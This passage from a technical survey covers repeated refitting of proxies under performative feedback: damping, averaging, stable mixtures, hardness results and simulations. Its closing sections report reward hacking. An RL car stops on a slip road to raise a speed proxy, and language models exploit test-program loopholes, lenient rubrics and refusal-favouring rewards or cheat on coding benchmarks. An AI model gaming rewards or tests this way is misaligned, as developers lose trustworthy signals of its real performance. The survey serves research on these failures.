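Refitting itself works in both environments. In the first, starting at θ = 0.5 with e = 0.01, exact refits raise θ by 0.01 per round and reach the stable point at 0.99 after 49 rounds. The paper attributes the difficulty at L ≥ 1 to "an unstable feedback loop", but neither loop in the proof is unstable. The difficulty is statistical, because each step is too small to detect in a limited sample. It is also a worst case, in which e shrinks as the sample grows. For any fixed e, a large enough sample would distinguish the two environments.

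L = 1 does not carry over to other problems either, because L, unlike ρ, changes with the units of the proxy. Mahrous and Di Pietro's guarantee for retraining with continuous-parameter proxies still requires Lβ/γ < 1. They also state that if people's best responses move by at most L per unit change in the classifier, the response map has sensitivity L. This is true in Wasserstein distance, but in total variation the sensitivity also depends on how concentrated the population is, and it is infinite if everyone has the same features.

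Their result for L below 1 is more relevant to refitting. They show that the data required for a given accuracy grow at least in proportion to 1/(1 − L)², so L = 0.5 requires about four times as much data as no feedback, and L = 0.9 about a hundred times as much. This is because feedback magnifies small errors. If the frequency of "yes" is a + Lθ, the stable point is a/(1 − L), so at L = 0.9 an error of 0.01 in estimating a moves the estimated stable point by 0.1. A loop can therefore meet the convergence condition and still settle at the wrong point when each round has few labels.

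This magnification depends on predictions being partly self-fulfilling, as they are in both of the paper's constructions. With correct labels, an exploit usually produces the opposite feedback. If the frequency is a − Lθ, the stable point is a/(1 + L), and at L = 0.9 the same error of 0.01 moves it by only about 0.005. Such loops are at risk of overshooting, which this result does not cover.

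## Slower, averaged and randomized refitting

A designer can often stabilize an overshooting loop by slowing it down. *Damping* means moving only a fraction a of the way from the current proxy θ to the new fit G(θ), so the next proxy is (1 − a)θ + aG(θ). In the one-dimensional example, each refit sets θ to the mean of the data, which is 1 + εθ. With damping, each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by 1 − a(1 − ε).

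With ε = −1.5, the multiplier is 1 − 2.5a. Plain refitting (a = 1) overshoots the stable point by more each round, but damping corrects this. Any positive a below 0.8 converges, and a = 0.4 reaches the stable point in one round. With ε = +1.5, the multiplier is 1 + 0.5a, which is above 1 for every positive a, so damping only slows the fits' runaway movement away from the stable point at −2.

For this loss, a damped refit is a gradient step of size a. The case of ε = +1.5 therefore illustrates a general result that Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) prove in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*: once ε reaches γ/β, there are problems on which gradient steps of any size fail to converge, even if the size changes from round to round.

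Damping has the advantage of leaving the stable point at 0.4, because a proxy that equals its own refit stays the same for any value of a. The quadratic penalty discussed earlier moved the stable point to 0.32.

A sharper response requires heavier damping. In the earlier example with one exploit, refitting multiplies a small error by −1/(4τ) near the tie. Damped refitting converges to the tie only if a is below 2/(1 + 1/(4τ)), which is 0.077 at τ = 0.01 and 0.008 at τ = 0.001. At the tie, half of the policy's answers are still exploits.

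If the response jumps, no fixed a is small enough to guarantee convergence. In the step-shaped example, the outcome is 0 when the forecast is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. With a = 0.1, the forecasts end up alternating between 0.474 and 0.526. The forecast barely moves, but the outcome still flips between 0 and 1 every round.

### How often to deploy, and how fast the population reacts

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compare two schedules for a designer who updates a proxy by gradient steps on single data points. Under *greedy* deployment, the designer deploys the updated proxy after every step. Under *lazy* deployment, the designer approximates a full refit by taking many steps on data from the deployed proxy before replacing it. Both schedules converge when ρ is below 1.

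Feedback slows the greedy schedule by reducing the effective curvature from γ to γ − εβ. At ρ = 0.9, only a tenth of the curvature remains, and the bound on the number of deployments grows about a hundredfold. The lazy schedule uses fewer deployments but more data. Ignoring constants, reducing the average squared error to 0.0001 takes about 10,000 deployments with the greedy schedule and about 100 with the lazy one, if the lazy schedule's number of data points per deployment grows with the square of the round number.

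Above the threshold, which schedule is better depends on the direction of the feedback. With ε = −1.5, greedy steps of shrinking size damp the swings and converge to 0.4, while a lazy schedule behaves like full refitting and swings wider each time. With ε = +1.5, both fail. In RLHF, a greedy schedule would require training the policy again after every small change to the reward model, so what developers do is closer to the lazy schedule.

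Whether refitting converges depends on how fast the population adjusts, as well as how fast the designer does. Anagnostides and colleagues credit Zrnic and colleagues (2021) with showing that learning can become stable if the proxy and the population adjust on separate timescales. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2022) analyses populations that adjust gradually. In one of its models, each round's data are a mixture of the previous round's data, with weight 1 − δ, and the full response D(θ), with weight δ. If each refit sets θ to the mean of the data, this loop is identical to damping with a = δ. The swings at ε = −1.5 therefore die out if the population covers less than 80 per cent of the distance per round, even if the designer does not damp the updates. A policy that trains only briefly against each new reward model might have a similar effect.

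Brown and colleagues' convergence theorem appears to require a stricter condition than the original one, ε(1 + β/γ) < 1, where ε now limits how far one round's data can move per unit change in either the proxy or the previous data. Their example shows that the stricter condition is necessary. When the previous data are at d, the response to θ is 1 + εd + εθ. Each refit sets θ to d, so the next fit is 1 + 2εθ, and the loop diverges once ε exceeds ½. The original condition would allow any ε below 1.

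The two conditions agree when sensitivity is measured after the data have fully reacted. If the designer keeps θ fixed, the data in this example settle at (1 + εθ)/(1 − ε), so the settled response has sensitivity ε/(1 − ε). Requiring β/γ times this sensitivity to be below 1 gives Brown and colleagues' condition. A designer who measures only the first round of a slow reaction will underestimate ρ.

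Brown and colleagues also study *delayed* refitting, in which the designer keeps each proxy until the data have nearly settled. This also converges, but their bound on the number of rounds is higher than for refitting in every round. Delayed refitting can need fewer refits, which matters when retraining takes a lot of resources.

### Averaging snapshots

Designers can also fit each proxy to data from several past rounds. Khorsandi and colleagues call the data from one round a snapshot and study refits to weighted combinations of snapshots. The weights add up to 1, so the stable points are the same as for plain refitting.

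In the one-dimensional example with ε = −1.5, averaging the last two snapshots is enough to make the swings die out, shrinking them by about 13 per cent per round. When feedback in this example overshoots, averaging n snapshots raises the limit on the size of ε from 1 to n, because successive errors have opposite signs and partly cancel. With ε = +1.5, the errors all have the same sign, so averaging doesn't cancel them and the fits still diverge.

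Khorsandi and colleagues conclude that, in the chi-squared setting of the previous section, averaging two snapshots raises the limit on the contraction ratio √ε M/γ from 1 to 2/√3 (about 1.155). They state this as a general result, but a small calculation that is not from their paper shows that the limit cannot hold for every problem.

Suppose there are two equally common kinds of case, and the proxy predicts one number for each. The two predictions form a point in the plane, which must stay within 0.01 of the origin. Every outcome is +1 or −1, and the two average outcomes are the coordinates of the point after it is rotated by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) around the origin and moved 10 per cent further out. With squared loss, the contraction ratio is about 1.11, and the only stable point is the origin. Yet refits to the average of the last two snapshots spiral outwards from almost any start,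 then circle the edge of the permitted disc for ever, taking about 94 rounds per turn. Successive errors point in nearly the same direction, so averaging removes very little of them.

Khorsandi and colleagues also prove limits on what averaging can gain. In the Wasserstein setting, the error on at least one problem shrinks no faster than (ρ/2)ᵗ after t rounds, however the designer weights past snapshots. Plain refitting guarantees ρᵗ. Adding a penalty for moving away from the last proxy, which for squared loss amounts to damping, does not improve on this limit. In their credit-scoring simulation, using two snapshots instead of one cut the change in loss after each deployment by nearly half, and lengthening the window further helped less and less.

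### Data that do not react

Some of a designer's data may come from a source that the proxy does not affect, such as human comparisons of answers from other models. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) assume that a share α of each round's data comes from such a source and prove that this lowers the contraction ratio from ρ to (1 − α)ρ.

Unlike damping, outside data can stop runaway feedback. With ε = +1.5 and α = 0.4, the loop's slope falls to 0.9 and refitting converges. The drawback is that the stable point moves, from −2 to 6 if the outside data have mean 0.

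If the outside source drifts, the stable point drifts too, and refitting has to follow it. Lee and Zrnic bound the total excess loss relative to a designer who always deploys the current stable point. Their bound is proportional to the initial error plus the total distance the stable point travels, divided by 1 − (1 − α)ρ. In the earlier example, suppose the outside mean rises by 0.01 per round. The stable point then rises by 0.04 per round, and the fits trail 0.4 behind it. Refitting tracks drift much better when the feedback is self-correcting. With ε = −1.5 instead, the stable point moves by only 0.002 per round and the fits trail by 0.001.

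Outside data can keep the fits away from a jump, although they cannot make an infinite sensitivity finite. In the step-shaped example, if 60 per cent of the data are outside outcomes that always equal 0, a forecast below ½ produces an average outcome of 0.4, so a forecast of 0.4 is stable. If the outside outcomes average ½, the fits keep landing on opposite sides of the jump unless all the data come from outside.

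### Past the threshold

The PPAD-hardness result mentioned earlier suggests that no efficient search can find a stable proxy in every case where refitting fails. Anagnostides and colleagues prove hardness even when ρ is only slightly above 1.

A standard picture of PPAD is an enormous network of one-way paths. A short program lists the neighbours of any junction, and we know one junction where a path starts. The task is to find a junction where a path ends, or another where one starts. One must exist, but following the path to it can take exponentially many steps, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone, and finding one in a general game is equally hard. An efficient method for finding stable proxies would therefore also find Nash equilibria efficiently.

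The proof applies damping to the population's response rather than to the refitting. For any function T whose fixed points are hard to find, the population responds to θ with (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ), a damped version of T. With squared loss, each refit equals this response, so the stable points are exactly the fixed points of T. If T changes by at most K per unit change in θ, then ρ is at most 1 + λK, which approaches 1 as λ shrinks. However, the distance from a proxy θ to its refit is only λ times the distance from θ to T(θ), so a smaller λ requires a more accurate search.

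In the sharpest version of the result, hard problems exist at ρ of at most 1.07 for an accuracy of 0.001, and at most 1.68 for 0.01. In these problems, the loss is squared error, the response is a straight-line function of the parameters, and each parameter lies between 0 and 1. Without those limits on the parameters, finding the stable point would only require solving a system of linear equations.

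Anagnostides and colleagues also show that any method that learns about the response only through refits needs exponentially many of them in the worst case. They find an efficient algorithm for ρ slightly above 1, but the margin shrinks with the fourth power of the desired accuracy.

These results concern worst cases with many parameters. With a single parameter and a continuous response, the designer can deploy the midpoint of the range, check whether the refit is higher or lower, keep that half, and repeat. Ten deployments locate a stable point to within a thousandth of the range. A reward model has far too many parameters for this method, but the proof gives no reason to think that its response resembles the hard cases.

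### Stable mixtures from no-regret learning

Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by looking for a *stable mixture* rather than a single stable proxy. A stable mixture is a random choice among several proxies that does at least as well, on average, as any single proxy on the data they jointly induce. They prove that such mixtures are easy to find for every response map, including those with jumps.

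The method relies on *no-regret* learning, a standard tool for making repeated decisions against an unpredictable opponent. In each round t, a learner picks θₜ and then incurs a loss ℓₜ(θₜ). The learner's *regret* after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single θ in hindsight. A no-regret learner guarantees that the average regret per round goes to zero as T grows, even if an opponent chooses each loss after seeing θₜ.

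The response map is one such opponent. It receives θₜ and returns a data point zₜ from D(θₜ), which determines the loss ℓ(zₜ; θ). The regret guarantee therefore applies, and the deployed proxies did almost as well on average, on the data actually collected, as any fixed alternative. The mixture picks one of the T deployed proxies at random, so its expected loss is the average of the proxies' losses on fresh data from their own responses. The difference between the losses on fresh and collected data is noise with mean zero in every round, so it averages out. No single proxy can therefore beat the mixture by more than the average regret. This argument never compares D(θ) with D(θ′), so it holds whether or not the response is smooth.

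Fitting only to the latest data does not have low regret. In the step-shaped example, its alternating forecasts have a squared error of 1 in every round, whereas a constant forecast of ½ would have had an error of ¼ on the same outcomes.

Fitting to *all* past data does have low regret when the loss is strongly convex. In the same example, each forecast is then the average of all outcomes so far. Starting from 0, the loop runs as follows:

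| Round | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | ½ | 0 |
| 4 | ⅓ | 1 |
| 5 | ½ | 0 |
| 6 | ⅖ | 1 |
| 7 | ½ | 0 |
| 8 | 3/7 | 1 |

The forecasts converge to ½, the performative optimum, while the outcomes keep alternating. No single forecast is stable, but the mixture is nearly stable because its pooled data contain equal numbers of zeros and ones, for which ½ is the best fit. Under Farina and Perdomo's general bound, no fixed forecast can beat the mixture by more than about 0.008 after 1,000 rounds.

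For squared error, fitting to all past data is damping with a shrinking step, since round t moves the average 1/t of the way to the new data's mean. This is why it succeeds where a fixed step of 0.1 left the forecasts alternating between 0.474 and 0.526. It is also why it does not reverse runaway feedback. With ε = +1.5 and θ limited to the range from −10 to 10, a loop that starts at 0 drifts up to 10, where the data have mean 16, and stays there only because θ cannot go higher.

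The proof allows the data to depend on the whole history of proxies, so it covers a developer who keeps training the same policy from round to round, which the original theorem excludes. The result is then a stable *sequence*, meaning that no fixed proxy would have done better on the data from the whole run.

### How many deployments a mixture needs

In a second paper, from September 2026, Farina and Perdomo give a direct reason why stable mixtures exist. The argument uses a game in which a designer picks a mixture and a critic picks one rival proxy. The critic wins by the amount that the rival beats the mixture on the mixture's data. If the critic has to choose first, the designer can copy the rival and draw. For convex losses, the order of choice does not matter, by the minimax theorem. So even when choosing first, the designer can find one mixture that no rival beats by more than an arbitrarily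 small margin.

The paper turns this argument into an algorithm that repeatedly cuts away part of the parameter space. To bring the mixture within a gap s of stability, the algorithm needs roughly d log(1/s) deployments, where d is the number of parameters. Gradient descent needs on the order of 1/s². If the slope of the loss and the width of the parameter range are both at most 1, the bound for gradient descent gives 22,500 deployments for a gap of 0.01. At that accuracy, the new algorithm needs far fewer deployments than gradient descent for a scoring rule with ten parameters, but far more for a reward model with a billion, because the gradient descent bound does not grow with d.

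Farina and Perdomo also connect mixtures to the original theorem. If ρ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the proxies in a mixture from their algorithm gives a single proxy that is approximately stable. This includes ρ = 1, where plain refitting can alternate forever. If ρ is above 1, averaging can fail to give a stable proxy. In the step-shaped example, the average forecast is close to ½, and no forecast near ½ is stable by itself.

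The theorem fails without a convex loss, so it does not cover neural reward models. For example, suppose that θ lies between 0 and 1, the response copies the proxy (z = θ), and the loss is 1 − (z − θ)², which rewards a proxy for being far from the data. Every proxy then has a loss of 1 on its own data. For any mixture, at least one of the proxies 0 and 1 has a mean squared distance of ¼ or more from the data, so its loss is at least ¼ lower than the mixture's.

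### What a stable mixture is worth

The guarantee limits the proxies' average prediction loss but does not directly limit what the optimizer does. In the earlier example with one exploit, suppose the policy is a perfect optimizer. It uses the exploit in every answer when the exploit's lead θ is above 0 and never when θ is below 0. Suppose also that the developer fits to all past rounds and that each round adds the same pull towards the mistaken default. The fitted θ is then (0.5 − P)/(0.5 + P), where P is the share of all past answers that used the exploit. This is positive when P is below 0.5 and negative when P is above it.

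P therefore approaches ½ and θ approaches 0, while the policy keeps switching between using the exploit in every answer and using it in none. A developer who watches only the reward model's parameters would conclude that the loop has settled.

Permanently deploying θ = −0.01 would do better by both measures. The policy would never use the exploit, and the average loss would be about 0.26 instead of 0.50. This proxy is not stable, because without exploits in the data the next refit would return θ to +1. The mixture is stable only in the sense that no fixed proxy does better on the mixture's data, half of which are exploits.

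If the pull towards the default does not grow with the number of rounds, the policy instead abandons the exploit after the first correction, as it did in the earlier variant that kept the first round's comparisons at full weight. Keeping old data can therefore eliminate an exploit, not just stabilize a mixture, but only if the correction remains strong relative to whatever caused the mistake.

The theorem also assumes that the optimizer responds to the particular proxy the designer draws. A developer could satisfy this assumption by drawing one past reward model at random and training a fresh policy against it. The guarantee does not apply if the developer instead trains one policy against the average score of all the reward models, because that policy responds to a single combined proxy, which may have an exploit of its own.

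### Mixtures of policies in reinforcement learning

*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) finds that, without assumptions, only a weaker form of Farina and Perdomo's result carries over to performative reinforcement learning, where the environment responds to the learner's policy.

Mandal distinguishes two kinds of stability. A mixture of policies is *locally* stable if no rival policy's actions would have gained anything on average in the states the deployed policies visited. It is *globally* stable if no rival policy would have earned more in the same environments, even by reaching different states. An algorithm that raises the probability of each action according to its past value achieves local stability however the environment responds, with a gap that shrinks as 1/√T.

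Sometimes no mixture can be globally stable. Mandal's example is a chain of stages, each with two actions. One action is always safe, the other sometimes ends the run, and the only reward comes after the last stage. The environment sets which action is safe throughout the chain, always using the arrangement in which the deployed policy does worse.

In an example with ten stages, the unsafe action has a 20 per cent chance of causing failure at each stage. Policies that choose almost evenly between the two actions survive about 35 per cent of the time. If their slight biases make the environment alternate between its two arrangements, changing the action at any single stage doesn't help on average, so the mixture of these policies is locally stable. But a policy that always takes the first action survives every time under one arrangement and 11 per cent of the time under the other, for an average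 of 55 per cent. Mandal proves that for any mixture in this example, some policy has a survival rate at least 6 percentage points higher than the mixture's.

The failure occurs because probabilities multiply across stages. With one stage, the rival's average equals the even policy's survival rate, and the two kinds of stability coincide. Over several stages, consistent behaviour that is sometimes right at every stage can beat the even policy, which is right half the time at each stage.

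Mandal recovers global stability, up to a remaining gap, if the environment's transitions always stay within a distance εₚ of some fixed reference. The transitions may change abruptly within that range, and the rewards may respond in any way. The gap is at most gεₚ/(1 − g)³, where g is the discount factor. At g = 0.9 and εₚ = 0.01, this bound is 9, while no policy can earn more than 10, so the guarantee is very weak unless the transitions barely respond. Mandal also proves that, with a limited number of sampled runs, no algorithm can guarantee a gap below order gεₚ/(1 − g).

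For a language model that writes a single answer, the transitions are fixed, so εₚ is 0 and the remaining gap disappears, no matter how sharply the rewards respond. The gap returns for an agent that interacts with people or other programs that adapt to its policy.

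## Simulations that push refitting past the bound

The convergence theorem guarantees that refitting settles when ρ is below 1, and theorists have designed problems with ρ above 1 on which it fails. Simulations show what happens above 1 on more ordinary data. In each one, the experimenters write the response map, so they know how strongly the data react and can raise the sensitivity as they choose.

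### Loan applicants who all shift together

Perdomo and colleagues used 18,357 loan records from Kaggle, 45 per cent of them defaults. Each record has ten features, and applicants could game three of them: use of credit lines, number of open credit lines and number of real estate loans. In each round the bank fitted a logistic regression with a quadratic penalty. Every applicant then changed the three features from x to x − εθ, where θ holds the regression's weights on those features. Gaming did not change who defaulted, and each refit used all the records, so there was no sampling noise.

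Refitting converged within a few rounds for small values of ε and did not converge for large ones. Only ε = 0.01 met the theorem's condition. In a smaller version with two features, both open to gaming, the fits oscillated when ε was large.

In a second paper on the same simulator, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give β = 4.72 and γ = 0.054 for the original data, so the theorem requires ε below about 0.011. They ran experiments at ε = 100, nearly 9,000 times that limit, and full refitting still converged. They used the point it converged to as the stable point when measuring distance in the experiments.

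### Where the gap comes from

A one-feature version of the loan problem, worked out here and not taken from either paper, shows how such a gap can arise. Let the feature x be spread evenly around 0 with variance 1. Let the outcome y be +1 for default and −1 for repayment, equally common, with a covariance of 0.2 with x. The bank predicts y by θx, with loss ½(y − θx)² and a penalty of 0.05θ²/2. Every applicant lowers x by εθ. The refit is then

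θₜ₊₁ = 0.2/(1.05 + ε²θₜ²).

A large weight causes heavy gaming, which adds the same offset to everyone's feature and makes the feature a worse predictor in a model without an intercept. The next refit therefore lowers the weight, gaming subsides, and the following refit raises the weight again. Refitting converges from any starting point if ε is below about 10.8. At ε = 20, the weight ends up alternating between 0.176 and 0.015.

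The theorem covers this loop only for ε below 0.016, but refitting still converges at an ε more than 600 times as large. Part of the gap arises because the theorem uses the worst-case curvature as γ. The worst case is an applicant with x = 0, for whom the only curvature is the penalty's 0.05. Averaged over all applicants, the curvature is at least 1.05, which is 21 times as much. The logistic regression's γ of 0.054 is likewise just the weight of the penalty.

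The rest comes mainly from the shift being the same for every applicant. The sensitivity ε measures the full distance applicants move, but a common shift hardly affects the fit until it is about as large as the spread between applicants. An unpenalized intercept would absorb the whole shift, so the weight would be 0.19 after every refit and the loop would settle at any ε. The published loss for the credit simulator penalizes every parameter, so an intercept there could absorb only part of the shift.

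### A design that fails exactly at the bound

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also used the earlier one-dimensional example with a positive ε. Unlike in the previous design, refitting here stops converging right at the theorem's limit, which is ε = 1. The data are normally distributed with mean 10 + εθ and standard deviation 0.1.

They used this design to compare the greedy and lazy schedules from the previous section. All their values of ε were below 1. Greedy deployment did better when ε was small, and lazy deployment did better when ε was close to 1. In the lazy schedule, the k-th deployment lasted k gradient steps, so 50,000 steps took about 316 deployments.

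On the credit data, greedy deployment did better at ε = 0.001, which is inside the bound, and lazy deployment did much better at ε = 100. The theoretical step size for greedy deployment contains γ − εβ, which is negative at ε = 100, so the experimenters dropped the dependence on ε and chose a multiplier by trial and error. Lazy deployment approximates full refitting, so its success at ε = 100 is consistent with the earlier result that full refitting converges there.

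### Failure with 1 per cent of passive agents

Jagadeesan and colleagues simulated agents whose responses jump. Half of their 100,000 individuals were qualified, with a feature distributed normally around 1, and half were unqualified, with the feature centred on 0. An institution repeatedly chose the threshold with the fewest errors. Refitting converged when everyone best-responded, but oscillated substantially when 1 per cent never changed their features.

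Their Proposition 2 implies that these swings are largest when the passive group is small. The threshold oscillates between the best value without gaming (0.5 here) and an upper value that rises as the passive share shrinks. With few passive people to misclassify, the institution can keep raising the threshold for longer before dropping back becomes the better choice.

The large oscillations subsided when each agent misread the threshold it was responding to, with a random error of variance 0.1. This error is large, with a standard deviation of 0.32, about a third of the distance between the two groups' centres. The simulation shows that imperfect agents can reduce the oscillations, but it doesn't show that small imperfections are enough.

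The institution minimizes its number of errors, a loss with no curvature or smoothness, so ρ is undefined here and can't be used to compare this failure with the credit result. The two simulations differ in both the response and the loss, and either difference could explain the different outcomes.

### Neural networks and applicants who redraw at random

For neural networks, Mofakhami and colleagues designed a response called *resample-if-rejected*. It is the random redrawing described earlier, with a chance of rejection that depends on the classifier's prediction and a second draw that is always accepted. One case that motivated it is a social media user who edits a post after an automatic filter blocks it. They report that neural networks reached stable classifiers on real data that shifted this way.

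The people in this model react to the classifier but don't optimize against it. Someone who is rejected redraws their features at random and may end up with features that the classifier scores even lower. If g is the chance of rejection for a given set of features and ḡ is the average chance over all possible redraws, the response multiplies the frequency of those features by 1 − g + ḡ. This factor is always below 2, so no combination of features can become twice as common as it was originally, however highly the network scores it. By contrast, a policy that optimizes against a reward model can make a rare answer thousands of times as common.

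Khorsandi and colleagues used the same kind of response on the Kaggle credit data to test refitting on several past rounds at once. They compared windows of one, two and four rounds, half of all rounds, and all rounds, averaging 500 runs for each. Adding a second snapshot nearly halved the loss shift, as mentioned in the previous section, and it still did so after 50 rounds.

They measured how much a proxy's loss changed when the data reacted to its deployment. This change can be small because the loop is near a stable point, or because the proxy has hardly moved since the last round. A designer who moved the proxy 1 per cent of the way to each new fit would see small changes from the start, even far from a stable point. The result shows that averaging makes each deployment less disruptive, but it is weaker evidence that the loop reaches a stable point sooner.

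Their other test measured the actual distance to the stable point, but stayed inside the sensitivity bound. It used ε = 2.49, β = 1 and γ = 5, which gave ρ = 0.498. The response was linear, and each coordinate of the data depended on the same coordinate of the proxy and the preceding one. As their theory predicts, no averaging window made the error shrink faster than the lower bound allows.

### A transition at L = 1

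Mahrous and Di Pietro tested their threshold for prediction sets, which should contain the true label 90 per cent of the time. They used twelve values of the sensitivity L from 0.7 to 1.2, with 300,000 samples and 2,000 repetitions. The proxy θ forecasts the frequency of "yes". The actual frequency is 0.05 + L(θ − 0.05) + 0.01 in one environment and 0.02 lower in the other, with both limited to between 0.01 and 0.99. As L approached 1 from below, coverage stayed near 90 per cent only while the procedure returned both labels more and more often, which gives the user no information.

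Much of this pattern follows from the chosen numbers. In the first environment, the stable frequency of "yes" is 0.05 + 0.01/(1 − L), which passes 10 per cent at L = 0.8 and 90 per cent at about L = 0.988. Between those values, a set with only one label would be wrong more than 10 per cent of the time, so even a forecaster who knew the exact frequency would have to include both labels. If the offset were 0.001 instead of 0.01, this range would begin at L = 0.98.

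As in their impossibility proof, refitting itself works. Exact refits reach a stable point at every L in the sweep, including 1.2.

A separate test used the pair of environments from that proof, at L = 1. The procedure failed in about 74 per cent of runs with 500 samples, 89 per cent with 1,000 and all runs with 5,000 or more. Larger samples did worse because the proof makes the two environments more alike as the sample grows. (It also failed in every run with 100 samples.)

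The tests below L = 1 are more informative about the problems feedback causes. Mahrous and Di Pietro drew outcomes from a normal distribution centred on 0.3 + Lθ and looked for the smallest sample that brought coverage within 2 percentage points of the target. The required size was roughly 107/(1 − L)² + 97, or about 200 samples at L = 0 and 1,300 at L = 0.7. On the Kaggle credit data, prediction intervals calibrated on ungamed records fell well below 90 per cent coverage as gaming increased. Retraining first and then calibrating on fresh data kept coverage close to 90 per cent but widened the intervals.

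### The response is an assumption

The experimenters chose how the optimizer responds in these simulations, and mostly made the response linear in θ, so none of the simulations measures how sharply a real optimizer responds. In the credit simulator, the response is linear because the penalty for changing features is quadratic.

Changing only the cost in the one-feature example can produce a jump. Suppose that lowering x costs a constant 0.1 per unit and that x cannot fall below its original minimum. Nobody moves if θ is below 0.1, but everyone moves to the minimum if θ is above 0.1. The feature is then identical for all applicants and predicts nothing, so the refit sets its weight to 0. Gaming stops, the next refit restores the weight to 0.19, and everyone moves to the minimum again.

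This cycle never ends, even with an intercept, although adding one made refitting converge at any ε when the cost was quadratic. If applicants' costs differed widely, they would not all jump together, and refitting might converge. All these variants use the same records, penalty and fitting method, so the outcome depends on an assumption about costs that cannot be checked against the loan data.

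## Sudden onset of proxy exploitation as capability rises

Unlike the simulations above, reinforcement-learning experiments train an agent and let it find its own response. Most keep one flawed proxy fixed and make the agent more capable, and in some, exploitation begins abruptly.

The best-known case comes from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022). They built nine pairs of a true reward and a flawed proxy across four simulated environments: road traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on the proxy and measured the true reward. They varied the agents' strength mainly by changing the number of network parameters, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. They also tried longer training in Riverraid, finer control of acceleration in traffic, and more infection testing in the epidemic.

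True reward fell in five of the nine pairs as strength increased. In four of these (three in traffic and one in the epidemic), the fall was sharp and the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively as the network grew. Pan and colleagues call these changes phase transitions.

In one example, the agent controls a car joining a motorway, and programmed drivers control the rest. The designer wants short commutes, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Agents with small networks merge, which slows the traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stop on the slip road instead. The motorway then flows freely and the average speed rises, but the average commute gets much longer because the stopped car never arrives.

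Suppose 20 cars travel at 20 metres per second, and a merging car would travel at 15 and slow each of the others by 1. The average speed of all 21 cars is 18.8 if the car merges and 19.0 if it stops, so the proxy favours stopping.

### Smooth curves for reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found no such jumps. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimized language models against the smaller ones. Let d be the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. The true reward, relative to the start, closely followed

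- d(A − Bd) for best-of-n sampling, and
- d(A − B log d) for reinforcement learning,

where A and B are fitted constants. The first curve is a parabola, so true reward falls as gradually as it rose. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compares only two policy sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. True reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and true reward was almost the same. The paper warns that policies capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy might bring phase changes that break these trends.

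Later work also finds smooth curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a 70-billion-parameter judge and finds that performance grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence, up to a limit set by the amount of preference data.

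In a theoretical analysis, Khalaf and colleagues state that true reward has at most one turning point as best-of-n draws more samples. True reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The same holds for their Poisson variant and for exponentially tilted policies. These results assume that stronger optimization shifts probability steadily towards higher proxy scores, and that true reward is bounded and never negative.

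These conditions are too weak. Suppose that answers below the top tenth by proxy score are bad, those between the top tenth and the top thousandth are good, those between the top thousandth and the top hundred-thousandth are bad answers that exploit the proxy, and those above that are good. Best-of-n then returns a good answer 10 per cent of the time at n = 1, 95 per cent at n = 50, 6 per cent at n = 5,000 and almost always at n = 1,000,000, so true reward rises, falls and rises again. The result holds for these methods if true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises.

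Even a single turning point can be abrupt. If an exploit outscores every other answer, raising its share of best-of-n outputs from 10 to 90 per cent takes about 22 times as many samples, however rare the exploit was at the start. Under a tilted policy whose ordinary answers all have the same lower score, the share of an exploit that started at one in a million rises from 10 to 90 per cent when the temperature τ falls by only 27 per cent.

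During that small fall in τ, the policy's KL divergence rises from about 1 to about 12, so a plot of true reward against KL would spread a sudden change over a long stretch of the axis. Gao and colleagues' curves could hide such jumps, but KL rose steadily during their training runs, which suggests there were none.

### Language models of different sizes

Experiments from 2026 compare language models of several sizes trained on the same flawed reward, and their results conflict on whether larger models exploit it more or less.

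Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained models on programming problems using a test program with three known loopholes. They counted a solution as a hack if it passed at least 80 per cent of the flawed tests and less than 10 per cent of the complete ones. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had a weak model grade medical answers against a checklist. They measured how many newly credited items a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer questions about images using a reward that strongly favoured refusal, and had a larger model identify the hacks.

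| Experiment | Exploitation after training, by number of parameters |
|---|---|
| Beigi and colleagues | 8% at 1.5 billion, 48% at 7 billion, 65% at 14 billion |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | about 65% at 7, 14 and 32 billion |
| Yao and colleagues | 42.6% at 2 billion, 33.2% at 4 billion, 19.1% at 8 billion, 18.3% at 32 billion |

One possible explanation is that the exploits require different amounts of skill. Tricking a test program takes programming ability, whereas any model can refuse to answer. Model size is therefore a poor measure of how well a model optimizes.

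Comparisons of released models are even harder to interpret because, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, they do not separate size from differences in training and prompting. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives models coding tasks they can pass only by cheating, and finds that more capable models generally cheat more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

Longer training also makes an optimizer stronger, and its effect on exploitation varies too. In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, exploitation climbed gradually from 39 per cent. In the main run by Beigi and colleagues, sustained hacking began only around step 164. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), two models tried and failed to hack a coding test for about ten steps, solved problems honestly until about step 25, and then went back to hacking, this time successfully. Both models followed this sequence in all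 five repetitions.

### Whether the jumps are real

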